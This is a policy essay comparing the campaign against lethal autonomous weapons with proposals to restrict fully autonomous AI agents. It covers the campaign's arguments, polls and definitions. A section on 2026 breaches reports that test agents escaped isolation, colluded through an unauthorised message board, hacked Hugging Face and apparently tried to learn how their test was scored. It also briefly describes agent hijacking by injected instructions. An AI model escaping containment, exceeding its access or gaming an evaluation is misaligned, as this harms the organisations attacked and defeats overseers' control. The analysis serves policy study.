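# Lessons from the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons for restricting civilian AI agents

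## What the weapons campaign asked for and what the calls about software agents ask for

Lethal autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, has pressed governments since 2013 to agree a treaty against them. In November 2026 states gave their negotiators two more years to draft an instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. The call to restrict civilian AI agents is newer and much smaller. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked developers not to build agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

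Both demands concern how much a person may hand over to a machine. More than thirteen years of drafting and diplomacy on the weapons demand show where it is hard to turn such a demand into a rule.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A "killer robot", or autonomous weapon, is defined by what happens after someone switches it on. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews's report on the November 2026 talks, the weapon's sensors collect information, and it can then start an attack without anyone approving the strike, based on that information and on target characteristics that people defined beforehand. The operator may therefore not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone flown by remote control falls outside the definition as long as its operator chooses the target and decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, though AI can make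 its behaviour harder to predict or explain.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks by autonomous weapons as it does to any other attack. It requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough or whether autonomous weapons need new rules of their own.

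They have argued the point mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty provides a framework for restricting conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and its protocols contain the specific rules on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would need consensus, so a single state could block it.

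### How the campaign began

Academics organised first. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of people from robotics, ethics, law and security studies who wanted limits on military robots. Groups with experience of weapons treaties became involved three years later, when representatives of seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) met in New York on 19 October 2012 and set up the campaign. A month later Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published "Losing Humanity", a 50-page report in which they called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively.

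The public launch followed in London on 23 April 2013. Nine NGOs made up the first steering committee, including Human Rights Watch, Sharkey's robot arms control committee, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and the British group Article 36 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch became the coordinator. Several member organisations had worked on the successful campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The blinding lasers campaign was an encouraging precedent because states banned those weapons pre-emptively in 1995.

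The campaign got its subject onto a treaty body's agenda in about seven months. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, submitted a report calling for national moratoria. In November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 CCW states agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. That meeting and the two that followed were informal, but since 2017 states have negotiated in a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

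The coalition grew as the talks went on. In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told CCW delegates that it had more than 130 member organisations in 60 countries. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, lists more than 300 NGOs and academic partners in over 75 countries on its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch handed over coordination in 2021 but still sits on the steering committee, alongside newer members such as Amnesty International, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International.

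### From a complete ban to prohibitions and rules

At its launch, the campaign wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them, with no exceptions for careful users or remote places. Nobody would be allowed to develop or produce the weapons, let alone use them. The campaign asked states to adopt the ban by treaty and back it with national laws.

Human Rights Watch (2016), again with the Harvard clinic, explained why it would accept nothing less than a ban. Its report answered 16 arguments from the ban's critics. One was that armies could confine the weapons to settings with few civilians, such as deserts and the open sea, or to intercepting rockets in flight. Human Rights Watch replied that defenders of cluster munitions had also pictured a lone military target in an unpopulated desert, but armed forces went on to use them widely in populated areas, including in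 Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. On this reasoning, a rule that permits a weapon only in safe places fails once armies have stockpiled it. The precedent is relevant, but it applies more strongly to a weapon that troops can carry anywhere than to an interceptor fixed to one site, and interception was among the uses the critics had named.

The campaign's description of its target also changed. In 2013 it spoke of weapons that attack "without any human intervention". By 2016 Human Rights Watch was writing about weapons that lack meaningful human control over individual attacks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019) asked for a treaty that would prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without such control, and establish a general principle that states keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The change was substantive because whether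 a person intervened is close to a yes-or-no question, while control comes in degrees. Someone who approves a list of targets in a few seconds, with no means of checking it, has intervened, but few people would say they were in control.

In 2019 the campaign also adopted treaty elements that the Harvard clinic had drafted, and Human Rights Watch (2020) published them as the basis for negotiations. From then on, "ban" was no longer the only term used for the goal. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policy makers, cited the International Committee of the Red Cross in support of a treaty that combined prohibitions with regulations. By November 2022 Human Rights Watch (2022) counted more than 70 countries that saw a need for a treaty with "prohibitions and restrictions". Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary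 General* (2024) endorsed what diplomats call the two-tier approach, under which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and impose positive obligations on users of the rest.

The campaign now wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons. A system that fires only at incoming missiles, with a crew able to supervise and stop it, could presumably remain lawful. The 2013 demand would have prohibited every weapon that met the definition of full autonomy.

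In its 2024 submission, the campaign credits the CCW talks with producing a broad understanding among states that two tiers were necessary. That suggests the campaigners moved towards a position that many governments already found acceptable, rather than changing their minds about the danger. Stop Killer Robots still insisted on a legally binding instrument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a brief for states attending consultations in New York. The campaign has also widened some of its aims. It now opposes automated killing in policing and border control as well as in war, and its stated vision includes human control over emerging technologies that affect people's "lives, livelihoods, and relations with each other", which would cover a good deal of civilian software.

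### AI agents and the call to forgo some of them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text. Developers build an agent around it by adding ordinary software, often called a scaffold, that gives it tools, a memory of earlier steps and permission to keep acting. The user states a goal, and the model outputs a first step that the scaffold can execute, such as a web search. The scaffold runs the search and returns the results to the model, which outputs the next step. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the scaffold reaches a limit.

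Mitchell and colleagues define agents more abstractly, as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning settings where the same action does not always have the same result. In their example, a user asks for help with a paper for a machine-learning conference. An ideal agent would break the request into parts by itself, retrieve highly cited earlier papers, gather information on the subject and draft an outline from what it found. The user would not approve any of these steps separately.

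Companies began to market such systems in earnest at the end of 2024. Mitchell and colleagues include organising meetings, writing personalised social media posts and handling customer-support cases among the jobs people give them. These tasks used to require a person to deal with several programs or several other people. Agents also write and run code. Vendors use the word "agent" loosely, and some apply it to products that only answer a single prompt.

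Mitchell and her three co-authors, Avijit Ghosh, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and tools. They published it in February 2025 and revised it in October. Hugging Face had a stake in the subject because it had announced a software library for building agents in December 2024. They adapted their five-level scale of agent autonomy from that announcement. They object only to the top level, fully autonomous agents, because in their analysis the risks to people grow as users give up control. They think semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and they want those to continue.

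Their recommendations are about practice and research. They want developers and users to distinguish clearly between levels of autonomy. They also want technical and policy frameworks that preserve what they call meaningful human oversight, with reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on where it may operate. Finally, they want new methods for verifying that an agent stays within its intended limits and cannot override the constraints people have placed on it. The recommendations do not include a treaty, statute or regulator, whereas the weapons campaign named the legal instrument it wanted on the day it launched.

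Mitchell and colleagues face one objection that has no close parallel in the weapons debate. Several companies and researchers are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and some writers hold that such a system would by its nature be fully autonomous. If those writers are right, the paper's position opposes a central goal of the industry. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some level of control over any such system that is built. That answer assumes a system can have general intelligence without being fully autonomous, which those writers deny.

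A second call, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, appeared in July 2025 and extends the demand, at least in its title, from agents to AI as a whole. It cites work on autonomous weapons and human dignity, as well as Erich Riesen's moral case for developing and using such weapons.

Two other demands sound similar. One is to prohibit superintelligence, a ban based on capability that would cover any AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, even if it acted only on instruction. The other is to slow frontier development, the pace at which companies build the most capable models. This would not by itself stop anyone from making a fully autonomous agent out of an existing model.

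### Why compare them

Mitchell and colleagues survey autonomous machines in the physical world, including self-driving vehicles, robots and weapons, and call weapons perhaps the most controversial case. They say weapons that can engage targets without meaningful human control raise questions of accountability, moral responsibility and safety beyond those raised by purely digital agents. They treat such weapons as a related and graver case, and do not present the campaign against them as a model to copy.

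A rule on autonomous weapons or autonomous agents has to specify a decision that people may not delegate, such as choosing a target or choosing what code to run, whereas a ban on landmines specifies an object. The same drone or language model might therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the surrounding software allows it to do without human approval. The proposal by Mitchell and colleagues resembles both the early and the late demands of the weapons campaign. It rules out one category without exceptions, as the campaign did in 2013, and calls for safeguards on the systems below that category, much as the second tier of the campaign's later demands would.

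Both demands are also largely pre-emptive, though less so than when they were first made. Militaries are building autonomous functions into more and more systems, Anews reported, though public information does not always show how far a human took part in a given attack. Whether the demand about agents is still pre-emptive depends on which of the paper's definitions one uses. Its scale puts any system that creates and executes new code at the top level, and such systems are already in use. The definition in its introduction also requires the code to go beyond predefined constraints, which fits far fewer products.

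Few published works apply the weapons experience directly to civilian agents, but several have drawn on it for AI policy in general. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) studied when AI researchers manage to change policy, using the weapons campaign as the first of three cases. He treated the researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy aim. Drawing on earlier work by the political scientist Mai'a Cross, he argued that such networks are better placed to persuade governments when the issue is uncertain and prominent, and when the experts have access to decision-makers, get involved early, are more united than their opponents and have respected quantitative data to support them.

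Belfield found most of these conditions in place for AI researchers, but he noted a weakness in their data. Nobody could count the humanitarian harm done by weapons that armies had not yet deployed, and he thought this might continue to limit the case for a ban. Every pre-emptive proposal has this problem to some degree, but it should be smaller for a restriction on agents, because millions of ordinary transactions can show how less autonomous agents fail before anyone has to judge fully autonomous ones. Unity looks weaker in the agent case, because many of the relevant experts work for companies that are trying to make agents more autonomous.

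He also thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns at the same stage, which now seems too hopeful. The Cluster Munition Coalition formed in 2003 and got its treaty in 2008, while the campaign against autonomous weapons still has no treaty more than thirteen years after its launch.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims about their systems that outsiders can check, treated autonomous weapons as a special case within arms control for AI. It proposed that AI researchers and arms control specialists examine possible limits together, and acknowledged that little was known about what verification would involve. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, described progress on weapons as halting at best and blamed in particular the debates over how to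 define "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control". Mitchell and colleagues rely on close counterparts of these terms, "fully autonomous AI agent" and "meaningful human oversight", but define only the first.

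## Making the case: which arguments moved governments

Campaigners first had to persuade governments that autonomous weapons posed a distinct problem. They argued that machines cannot apply the law of armed conflict, that nobody would be held responsible for what the weapons did, that it is morally wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, and that cheap autonomous weapons would spread and make wars harder to control. There are serious objections to each of these arguments. Opponents of the weapons choose the moral argument most often when polled on their reasons, but it fared worst in the text that states agreed in September 2026.

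### Can a machine apply the law?

The legal argument starts from the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that both need human judgement. Attackers must also spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and recognising a surrender can depend on tone of voice, facial expression or body language. Proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done. The situation can also change between launch and strike. If machines cannot make such judgements reliably, and programmers cannot foresee every situation, the weapons will kill people unlawfully, so states should ban them.

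The claim about what machines cannot do is the weak point because it is a prediction about technology. Human Rights Watch wrote of machines that people must program in advance, which describes rule-based software better than models that learn from data. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that these weapons could become more accurate than soldiers. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) collects the usual reasons. An autonomous weapon has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It can also combine data from many sensors quickly, and it feels no fear or anger. The United States made this argument in a 2018 working paper for the CCW's expert group. Human Rights Watch answered that soldiers also feel compassion and a strong reluctance to kill, and that a repressive leader could count on machines to fire on a crowd when troops might refuse.

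Another reply accepts that some machines cannot apply the law but denies that a treaty is therefore needed. Russia has argued in the Geneva talks that using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is already illegal, so states only need to apply the existing rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) answers that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions open, and that specific rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. Russia's argument works well for a weapon that clearly fails the legal test but less well for a doubtful one, because each state reviews the legality of its own weapons.

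### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

A war crime requires an act and a guilty state of mind. An autonomous weapon can commit the act, but it has no state of mind for a court to judge, and punishing it would be meaningless. Human Rights Watch considered who else might be held responsible. The commander did not order the particular attack. Military law also holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but a commander may have had no warning of what the weapon would do and no time to stop it. The programmer and the manufacturer did not intend the attack and, in many cases, could not have foreseen it. Legal immunities would protect governments and, in the United States, their military contractors from victims' lawsuits. Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons could cause unlawful deaths for which nobody would be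 responsible.

Critics answer that armed forces already distribute responsibility through the chain of command and could do the same for autonomous weapons. A commander who deploys a weapon with disregard for the law, or a programmer who designs one with the same disregard, is accountable whatever the machine does after launch. Some add that it would be perverse to give up a weapon that kills fewer civilians just so there is always someone to blame. The United States has told the expert group that commanders and operators remain responsible under existing law.

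The two sides are partly discussing different cases. Releasing an unreliable weapon over a crowded town is a crime on either view. The hard case is an attack that nobody ordered or could reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary missiles also malfunction and kill people without anyone being to blame, but autonomous weapons would presumably make such cases more common. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC were still warning that responsibility for errors would become harder to establish. In the CCW's guiding principles of 2019, states accepted that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. Both sides can quote this principle because it affirms human responsibility without explaining how a court would assign it.

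### Dignity

The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. On this view, only someone who understands the value of a life should decide to end one. A machine lacks that understanding, so it treats the people it targets as objects. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, added in 2013 that handing the decision to a machine removes the chance for a human attacker to reconsider. Chile told the CCW in 2014 that human control was an "ethical imperative". Human Rights Watch credits the Holy See with the most detailed statement of the ethical case.

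The Red Cross and the UN now use the same argument. An expert at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes UN secretary general António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric as calling the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line".

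Critics reply that it may make no difference to the victim whether a person or a program chose the target, and that human soldiers often fall short of the standard the argument sets for them. Some also find dignity too vague to support a rule. The dignity argument still has an advantage over the legal one, because better sensors cannot settle the dispute about dignity either way. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer urged the campaign to put dignity first, because the legal charge that the weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters becomes less convincing as targeting improves.

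### Spread and speed

Weapons that need no crew and no radio link to an operator could be cheap to use in large numbers. Campaigners argue that once one military power fields them, its rivals will follow, and some of the weapons will reach armed groups and repressive governments. Opposing systems could also react to each other faster than people can follow, escalating a clash before anyone has decided to. Even the states that started the race would then be less secure. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter that focused on the danger of an arms race. By August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross described a race towards greater autonomy as "already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

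A government can accept the arguments against autonomous weapons and still decide to buy them. If future battles move too fast for human operators, a state that gives up these weapons may lose to one that keeps them, and a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it. Human Rights Watch replied that other systems offer many of the same benefits. Remote-controlled weapons already keep soldiers away from danger, semi-autonomous ones can be precise, and automatic defences can intercept missiles more predictably. This reply is weaker on the worry about rival states, because an enemy can jam the radio link of a remote-controlled drone, while a weapon that needs no link keeps working.

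### What polls and experiments show

Campaigners cite public opinion for legal as well as political reasons. Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, the "dictates of public conscience" help protect people in cases no treaty covers. If most people find a weapon abhorrent, campaigners can argue that it is unlawful before any treaty mentions it.

Human Rights Watch therefore commissioned polls. In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults online in 26 countries. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reported that 61% opposed the weapons, 22% supported them and 17% were unsure. Opposition had been 56% in January 2017. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again reported 61% opposition, this time across 28 countries. In ten of the 26 countries surveyed in 2018, including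 China, India and Russia, the samples over-represented wealthier people with internet access.

The 2018 respondents who opposed the weapons also chose their reasons from a list. Two-thirds (66%) said that machines should not be allowed to kill because this crosses a moral line. Just over half thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% expected technical failures. Only 21% thought the weapons would be illegal, so legality, which takes up most of the diplomats' time, was a minor concern for the people campaigners were speaking for.

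Public opinion did not dictate policy either. In the same poll, opponents of autonomous weapons outnumbered supporters by 52% to 24% in the United States and by 59% to 18% in Russia, while Israelis were evenly split at 41% each. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (2026) names these three countries' governments as the main obstacles to a binding commitment in November 2026.

Few people have thought much about autonomous weapons before being polled, so their answers may depend on what the pollster tells them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this on Americans. Some respondents received no context, while others read that the weapons would protect US troops or were more effective than the alternatives. According to Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found a majority of Americans opposed, 48% of the group without context were against the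 weapons, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Support rose when respondents read that the weapons were necessary. Horowitz (2016) concluded in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

Carpenter criticised Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She pointed out that all the added information favoured the weapons and none of it described malfunctions or dead civilians. She also thought the experiment measured the wrong thing, because she took conscience to mean what people feel is right before an expert invites them to set that feeling aside. Horowitz replied that he had left out unfavourable scenarios because her survey had already established that most people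 opposed the weapons. Her objection matters for the Martens Clause, but his experiment is more useful for predicting a political debate, because a government that wants the weapons will tell voters that they protect troops. The experiment cannot show how far opposition would harden if campaigners answered with accounts of failures.

Rosendorf and his co-authors tested three of the campaign's arguments against each other. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed force that planned to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could use a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one that chose the target itself. With no further information, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When respondents read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When they read that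 the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make that mistake, the odds rose about another tenfold. Together, these increases imply that roughly 60% would choose it. A larger advantage in accuracy made no significant further difference, so a sizeable minority still did not choose the autonomous drone.

The other two arguments, about accountability and human dignity, had much less effect. Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey, however, 57% thought legal responsibility would be harder to assign for such a drone. In that survey, 71% saw no difference in human dignity between the two drones, while 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. A follow-up with 836 of the original respondents measured concern for dignity with three questions, including one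 about an automated execution device for prisons. Respondents who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many accepted it when it was the more accurate option.

This complicates Rosert and Sauer's advice. Better technology may not be able to refute the argument from dignity, but these Americans, at least, set it aside when it competed with civilian lives. The moral objection probably did so well in the Ipsos poll because people were given a list of objections and not asked to make a trade-off. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend combining the moral argument with the argument about accidents, because the accident argument mobilises people now and the moral one would still stand if the machines improved.

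Some defenders of the weapons have suspected that the name "killer robots", which echoes the *Terminator* films, causes the opposition. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results for Good Authority, a political science website. Neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor asking half the sample about science fiction films beforehand had a significant effect on opinion overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if they had just answered questions about it, but they were a small group.

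The most recent survey suggests less hostility than the Ipsos polls did. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Respondents in every country rated a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system, which probably made it more acceptable. People who thought AI posed serious risks to society were slightly more supportive of the system than others. One explanation Jungherr and his co-authors consider is that people who see AI as powerful also want their own side to have it. If that is right, campaigners who stress how dangerous the technology is may strengthen the case for acquiring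 it.

### What governments were willing to write down

No one has run such an experiment on governments, so the nearest evidence is what they have agreed to. The one complete success is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch attributes it partly to the Martens Clause, which invokes public conscience. Experts at a series of Red Cross meetings had largely agreed that the lasers would offend that conscience. Shared horror at deliberate blinding then helped bring about the ban, even though states had not agreed that the lasers broke the core rules of humanitarian law. Moral revulsion can therefore move governments, at least when the weapon is specific and few armed forces depend on it.

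In September 2026 the expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its set of elements, a non-binding text meant as the basis for an instrument. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version dropped the reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian law, and it blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States. Narrowing the text also weakened the argument from human rights law that the right to life and the right to a remedy would limit the use of such weapons by police as well as armies. The text still states that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

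The dignity argument could persuade governments and still be left out of the text, because under the consensus rule a text contains only what the most reluctant state will accept. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, and some of them had been making the ethical case for over a decade. The reluctant states had accepted humanitarian law long before the campaign began, so the legal argument kept them in the talks, but it also let them say that existing law was enough. They removed the ethical argument, which would have justified new law.

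In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They doubted that it could repeat the success of those earlier campaigns, which they concluded it had copied too closely, and recommended changing the forum, the arguments and the design of the proposed rule. Autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have, and campaigners had no equivalent of the injured civilians who made the landmine campaign persuasive. As late as August 2026, experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) said there was no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, although Human Rights Watch wrote a few weeks later of growing reports that such weapons were already in use on the battlefield.

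### The same arguments against software agents

The legal argument weakens most when applied to civilian agents instead of weapons, because no single body of law governs what agents do. An agent that books travel is subject to contract and consumer law, one that handles patient records to privacy law, and one that trades shares to financial regulation. Most of these rules concern outcomes and do not require a judgement that only a person could make. Some do or come close, such as EU data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on people. An argument modelled on the weapons case could work for such decisions, but it would give no reason to stop an agent from reorganising a company's files.

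Responsibility is also easier to assign for civilian agents. The immunities that would defeat a lawsuit over an autonomous weapon do not normally protect a company whose agent deletes a customer's data. A claimant might still struggle to prove whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the firm that built the scaffold, the business that deployed the agent or the user who gave the instruction. Lawmakers could deal with that by deciding in advance who pays, so the problem is a better argument for liability rules than for a ban.

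The dignity argument is strong only when an agent makes a grave decision about a person. Rationing medical care or refusing welfare payments might qualify, but arranging meetings and answering customer complaints do not. The argument therefore supports restricting certain decisions, whatever software makes them, but gives little reason to limit an agent's general freedom to write code.

Of these arguments, the one about spread applies best to agents. Software costs almost nothing to copy, agents can act faster than a supervisor can read, and a company that holds back may lose customers to one that does not. The counterargument applies too, since every developer can cite its competitors as the reason to continue. But agents are mostly useful. Their benefits are immediate and go to the user, while the harms are scattered among people who may never learn that an agent was involved. Restricting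 agents would mean asking voters to give up something that saves them time, which supporters of a weapons ban never had to do.

The experiment with the two drones suggests that people will accept a machine that kills if they believe it makes slightly fewer mistakes. They will probably be at least as quick to accept one that files expenses. If a campaign against autonomous agents based its case on their errors, it would have to win before those errors became rare.

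### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as users give up control, without relying on any of the four arguments. To support this claim, they collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they cause. The statements came from research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies of working systems and news articles. They sorted the statements by values such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, and considered how higher levels of autonomy affect each one.

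They found that some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, while others grow with autonomy. For some values, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. Inaccuracy is an example of a risk that can grow. A person can notice and ignore a language model's wrong answer, but when the model chooses which tools to use, a mistake can lead it to use the wrong one. In an agent that takes many steps, each mistake becomes the starting point for the next, and a fully autonomous agent has no fixed limit on how far the results can drift from what the user wanted.

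A review like this can identify the harms people have described and offer a plausible mechanism linking them to autonomy, but it cannot establish how often the harms occur, how serious they are, or whether risk increases sharply between the fourth level and the fifth, where the paper recommends stopping. Testing for that increase would require comparing failures among agents doing the same work at different levels. The sources are also uneven because companies exaggerate what their products can do and journalists prefer stories about things going wrong.

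The review also records benefits that increase with autonomy, so whether one concludes that the highest level should not exist depends on how one weighs them. Mitchell and colleagues give most weight to safety. They single out the top level because an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control. When they published the paper in 2025, that was largely a warning about the future.

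### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her co-authors had written their paper. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of roughly 1,200 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible.

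Anthropic disclosed other cases at the end of July. Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Both developers later paused some of their work.

These incidents are better evidence for the mechanism that Mitchell and colleagues describe than anything in their review. Agents with wide freedom to run code got past limits that people had set, at companies with strong reasons and ample expertise to make those limits hold. The incidents also undermine the reply that careful developers can be trusted to contain what they build. They are weaker evidence for the restriction that the paper proposes. OpenAI had already set limits, so it could have argued before the incidents that its agents did not meet the definition of full autonomy. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which is far from how most customers use them. The most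 direct lesson is about how companies isolate dangerous tests, and a rule about that could leave ordinary agents unaffected.

Campaigners for restricting AI agents have one advantage over weapons campaigners when they discuss victims, because they can point to named organisations, confirmed intrusions and developers who have admitted that their systems were responsible. The responsibility gap that worries weapons campaigners hardly arose, because once investigators had traced the attack, everyone knew which company had been running the agents. But a technology firm with a breached server arouses less sympathy than a child injured by a landmine, and the harm from a breach is mainly lost staff time, exposed data and lost trust.

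Attacks that Mitchell and colleagues call hijacking might produce more sympathetic victims. An outsider feeds instructions to someone's agent and makes it hand over confidential information, which the attacker can use to ruin the person's reputation, take their money or find further targets. The victims would be individuals, possibly many of them. Most would probably appear in the records as victims of fraud or a data leak, with the agent's autonomy as one cause among several. A campaign would have to show case by case how autonomy contributed to the harm, whereas landmine injuries needed no such explanation.

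The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the clearest use so far of the AI incidents in the weapons debate. On 21 November 2026, when CCW states agreed to negotiate without promising a binding result, the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Its statement, as quoted by ABC Color, said that concern about autonomous weapons had sharpened during the year, and that there was no time to lose because AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The quoted passage names no incident, though the mention of testing fits the events of the summer. The ICRC was using the behaviour of AI systems to argue for regulating weapons, the reverse of the usual comparison.

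## Defining the thing to be restricted

A treaty against autonomous weapons needs a test for which weapons are autonomous, and that test largely determines what each army would have to give up. Some governments have used definitions that cover guns their navies installed in the 1980s, while others have used definitions that cover nothing anyone has built. The expert group was still settling its own definition on the last day of its mandate in September 2026. A restriction on software agents would need a similar test, and Mitchell and colleagues' scale is an early attempt at one.

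### What governments and the Red Cross have meant by autonomy

The US Department of Defense wrote the definition that most others resemble. Its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that a crew is watching and can override. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This category can include homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided the crew fires them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will find only the intended target. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

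The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and barely changed the definition. It replaced "human operator" with "operator", which could seem to allow a machine to be the operator. The legal scholar Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the decision still belongs to a human.

Critics of the weapons accepted almost the same wording as the Pentagon. Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) describes systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further human intervention." The Pentagon could use a broad definition because it was not proposing a ban. Its directive sets rules for design and testing and requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

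Britain used to have a much more demanding definition. In a 2011 doctrine note and again in its 2017 doctrine on drones, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would work out what its commander wanted from a general instruction, assess its surroundings and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. A weapon that followed preset rules, however complicated, counted only as automated. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments. The ministry later dropped it, and Britain had no working definition when a second Lords committee examined the subject in 2023.

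In April 2018 China gave the expert group a list of five features of lethal autonomous weapons. Such a weapon carries a lethal payload, operates without human intervention or control during the entire task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five to count, as the list seems to imply, the category is very small. In 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and proposed a separate "acceptable" class that would remain under human control.

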